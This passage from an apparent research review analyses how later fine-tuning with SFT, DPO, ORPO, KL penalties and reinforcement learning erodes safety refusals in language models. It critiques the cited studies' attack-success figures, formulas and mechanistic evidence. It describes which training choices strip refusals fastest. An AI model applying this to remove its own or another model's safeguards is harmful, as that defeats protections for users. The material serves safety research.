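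The researchers looked for surviving traces of refusal with a logit lens, which converts the hidden state after an intermediate layer to logits as if no layers remained. In the aligned model, refusal tokens overtook compliance tokens in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the logits of refusal tokens still rose through those layers, but those of compliance tokens rose earlier and went higher, so the signal towards refusing had survived but was outweighed. The measurement covers only harmful prompts, so it does not show that this signal still distinguishes them from harmless ones.

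In activation patching, copying the last layer's hidden state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance logits. A result like this is nearly guaranteed whenever patching replaces the whole hidden state after the last layer. The earlier layers provide better evidence, because the same replacement restored less of the gap there. If fine-tuning had done its damage early, the aligned model's hidden state from a middle layer should have restored most of it.

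The damage was easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. This fits the idea that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse. The tests after recovery measured knowledge and reading comprehension, not over-refusal, so some recovered models may have refused too often. One recovered model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions, fell by 10.6 points.

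Starting the response with "I'm sorry" also helped, lowering the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. Guo and colleagues see this as further evidence that safety-related representations survived. But Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in base models without safety training, so this result is weak evidence about what remained of the safety training.

### Six objectives for later fine-tuning

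Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the objective used in later fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train finished chat models on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity. They tested SFT, DPO, ORPO, SFT with a KL penalty, and two methods that change the prompt. Conditional fine-tuning adds a token that marks the desired kind of response. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates that behaviour with being asked for it.

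The paper reports little difference between the training objectives after short runs. In longer runs, robustness to disguised harmful requests fell fastest with SFT and DPO, and slowest with ORPO and the KL penalty. The averages over all run lengths for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support this ranking much less. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with its 95% interval.

| Later objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
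|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 1.9% | 12.4 ± 1.7% |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 10.9 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.6 ± 1.7% |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.5 ± 1.7% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 11.5 ± 1.7% |
| KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6% | 11.0 ± 1.7% | 12.0 ± 1.8% | 11.7 ± 1.7% |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4% | 10.8 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.8% |
| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4% | 12.4 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |

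Outside mathematics, all the intervals overlap. In mathematics, ORPO has the lowest average and the KL penalty the highest, but ORPO's interval still overlaps with that of SFT. The table does not refute the trend, because averaging over run lengths could hide a difference that appears only in long runs. However, the claim then rests on the longest runs, where the gaps between methods could be small. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ASR was 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. The ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems and the inoculation prompting model 73.5%, so ORPO's slight advantage came with much less learning.

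The data also differed, although the paper describes them as fixed. DPO and ORPO used pairs that included some unsafe rejected responses, which SFT did not use. ORPO's result may therefore show the benefit of continued safety training. The comparison between SFT and the KL penalty avoids this problem. The penalty gave a higher ASR than SFT in mathematics and slightly lower ones elsewhere.

It is also unclear which DPO loss the researchers used. The paper cites standard DPO, but its printed formula has no reference model and it lists no DPO settings. Without a reference model, the margin is *m* = β × (ln *p*(*w*) − ln *p*(*l*)), where *w* is the preferred response and *l* the rejected one. If their log-probabilities are −20 and −60, the margin starts at 4 when β = 0.1. The factor σ(−*m*), which scales the gradient, then starts at 0.018 instead of standard DPO's 0.5, so the initial gradient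 is 28 times weaker.

The printed formula for the KL method subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward moving away from the original model. This is probably a misprint. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001, so even with the correct sign, a divergence of 10 would add just 0.01 to the loss. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what a strong KL penalty would do.

### General preference training after SFT

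DPO can also erode refusals when the preference pairs don't teach anything about safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently*, by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, provides the clearest measurements, using one-billion-parameter models whose pretraining ended with either web text or safety text. After SFT, the two models refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell in later training.

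| Later training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

People cast the votes by comparing chatbots' answers on a public website. The run that used these votes had only about a third as many pairs as the UltraFeedback run, so its smaller losses do not show that human votes are safer.

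The safety text had to come last to protect refusals. When the researchers followed it with another 500 million tokens of web text, refusal fell by about 36 points during DPO, compared with 21 when the same web text came first. The safety text did not seem to work by teaching stock refusal phrases, because documents about norms and values contained more of them but gave no consistent protection.

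DPO changed the weights of both models by almost exactly the same amount, about 0.17% per layer, and moved their hidden states by similar distances. Like the invented networks A and B, the two models behaved alike but differed in retention. The weight and hidden-state measurements come from a single run of each model and don't identify what caused the difference, but they suggest that a developer can't predict a model's retention from how much training changes its weights or hidden states.

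Adding safety text after 49 billion tokens of pretraining gave an advantage of about 9 points, but adding the same amount after 4 trillion tokens gave an advantage of only 0.5. After DPO, the later web-text model still refused about 85% of harmful requests, compared with 57% for the early one, so some of the large losses in the table may reflect an undertrained model. The model trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were, so the safety text preserved refusals without clearly making the model safer.

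### Later training with reinforcement learning

When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a new task, its average score on other tasks fell by 28 to 39 points with SFT but by at most 3.4 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The other tasks included two safety benchmarks, but the paper reports only the overall averages. The small average drop with GRPO rules out a collapse in safety unless other scores rose sharply, but safety scores could still have fallen by a few points.

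A simulation offers one explanation for why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The simulated model's output distribution had two peaks, one for old abilities and one for the new task. SFT trains on fixed examples that may be far from anything the model writes, and fitting them drew probability away from the old peak. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so it moved the new-task peak and left the old one almost intact. When the distribution had only one peak, SFT caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very far from the model's existing outputs.

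On this account, DPO on fixed pairs should behave more like SFT than like reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a close relative of DPO that uses fixed pairs but no reference model. On science questions, SimPO and SFT both caused more forgetting than two on-policy methods, one of which used no negative examples. Whether the model generated the responses itself therefore mattered more than whether the loss pushed it away from bad ones. But the experiment measured the loss of prior knowledge, and refusals might behave differently.

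*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another explanation. In SFT, a model has to learn the wording of its examples as well as their meaning, and fitting the wording can shift its earlier decisions even if every example is correct. A reward that treats all correct answers alike does not have this effect. The proof covers a linear classifier that produces a single token, so it is only suggestive for language models, and it does not deal with refusals.

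Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models' responses to harmful requests before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers, and before and after SFT on worked solutions. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average with reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 with SFT. They conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind preserves safety.

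The average hides a split between the models. Two of the six reinforcement learning runs started from a mathematics model that gave harmful responses to about 60% of the requests, and they account for the whole reduction. A model that rarely refuses has few refusals to lose. The runs that started from instruction-tuned models are more relevant, and pooling the five test sets by size gives these rates of harmful responses:

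| Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| | SFT, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

All three reinforcement learning runs made the models slightly more harmful, but SFT made the same 32-billion-parameter model far more harmful. Other teams released the two SFT models, OpenThinker and s1.1, and used their own training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the training objective alone. The two SFT models also differ by 19 points, which suggests that the data matter a great deal.

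Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect no change in safety. As in RLHF, the best model reweights the original responses only according to their reward. If a response's chance of earning the reward is unrelated to whether it is safe, the share of safe responses stays the same. A harmful request has no correct mathematical answer, so no response to it would earn a reward and the probabilities of the responses would not change. However, the argument treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real network, training on mathematics changes weights that also process harmful requests.

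This probably explains why Lu, Tang and Cavallaro saw refusals fall by up to 18 points during reinforcement learning on arithmetic, although a program checked the answers and the training included a KL penalty. Their models could hardly find a common divisor at first and reached about 59% accuracy, so the task was far from what they already did. The simulation by Chen and colleagues predicts forgetting in that situation. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did not apply SFT to the same task, so it is still possible that SFT would have removed even more refusals.

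### Choosing the later examples

If damage comes from examples that fit the model badly, leaving them out of SFT should help refusals last. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, using Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. They ranked the examples by the size of the gradient each produced in the aligned model and fine-tuned on 3,000 at a time. Examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers that the chat model would normally answer at length.

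| Model | ASR before | Random examples | Largest gradients | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 9.8% | 15.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.1% | 12.7% | 18.4% | 5.8% |

Every run used the SFT loss, so the choice of examples alone produced the threefold difference in ASR. In a further test on sequences of tasks, training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. This supports the view that the training texts can matter more than the objective, although here the texts are those used in later fine-tuning, not those that taught the model to refuse. On-policy data would probably have a similar advantage, since a model's own responses tend to produce small gradients.

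Guo and colleagues found much larger losses. Training the same Llama model on 100 random Dolly examples raised its ASR from 6.2% to 66.9%. They used a different benchmark and different training settings, so the number of harmless examples is a poor guide to how many refusals a model will lose. When they selected Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the ASR still exceeded 50% every time. Careful selection reduced the damage under milder training, but it did not stop refusals from collapsing when the later training disturbed the whole model.
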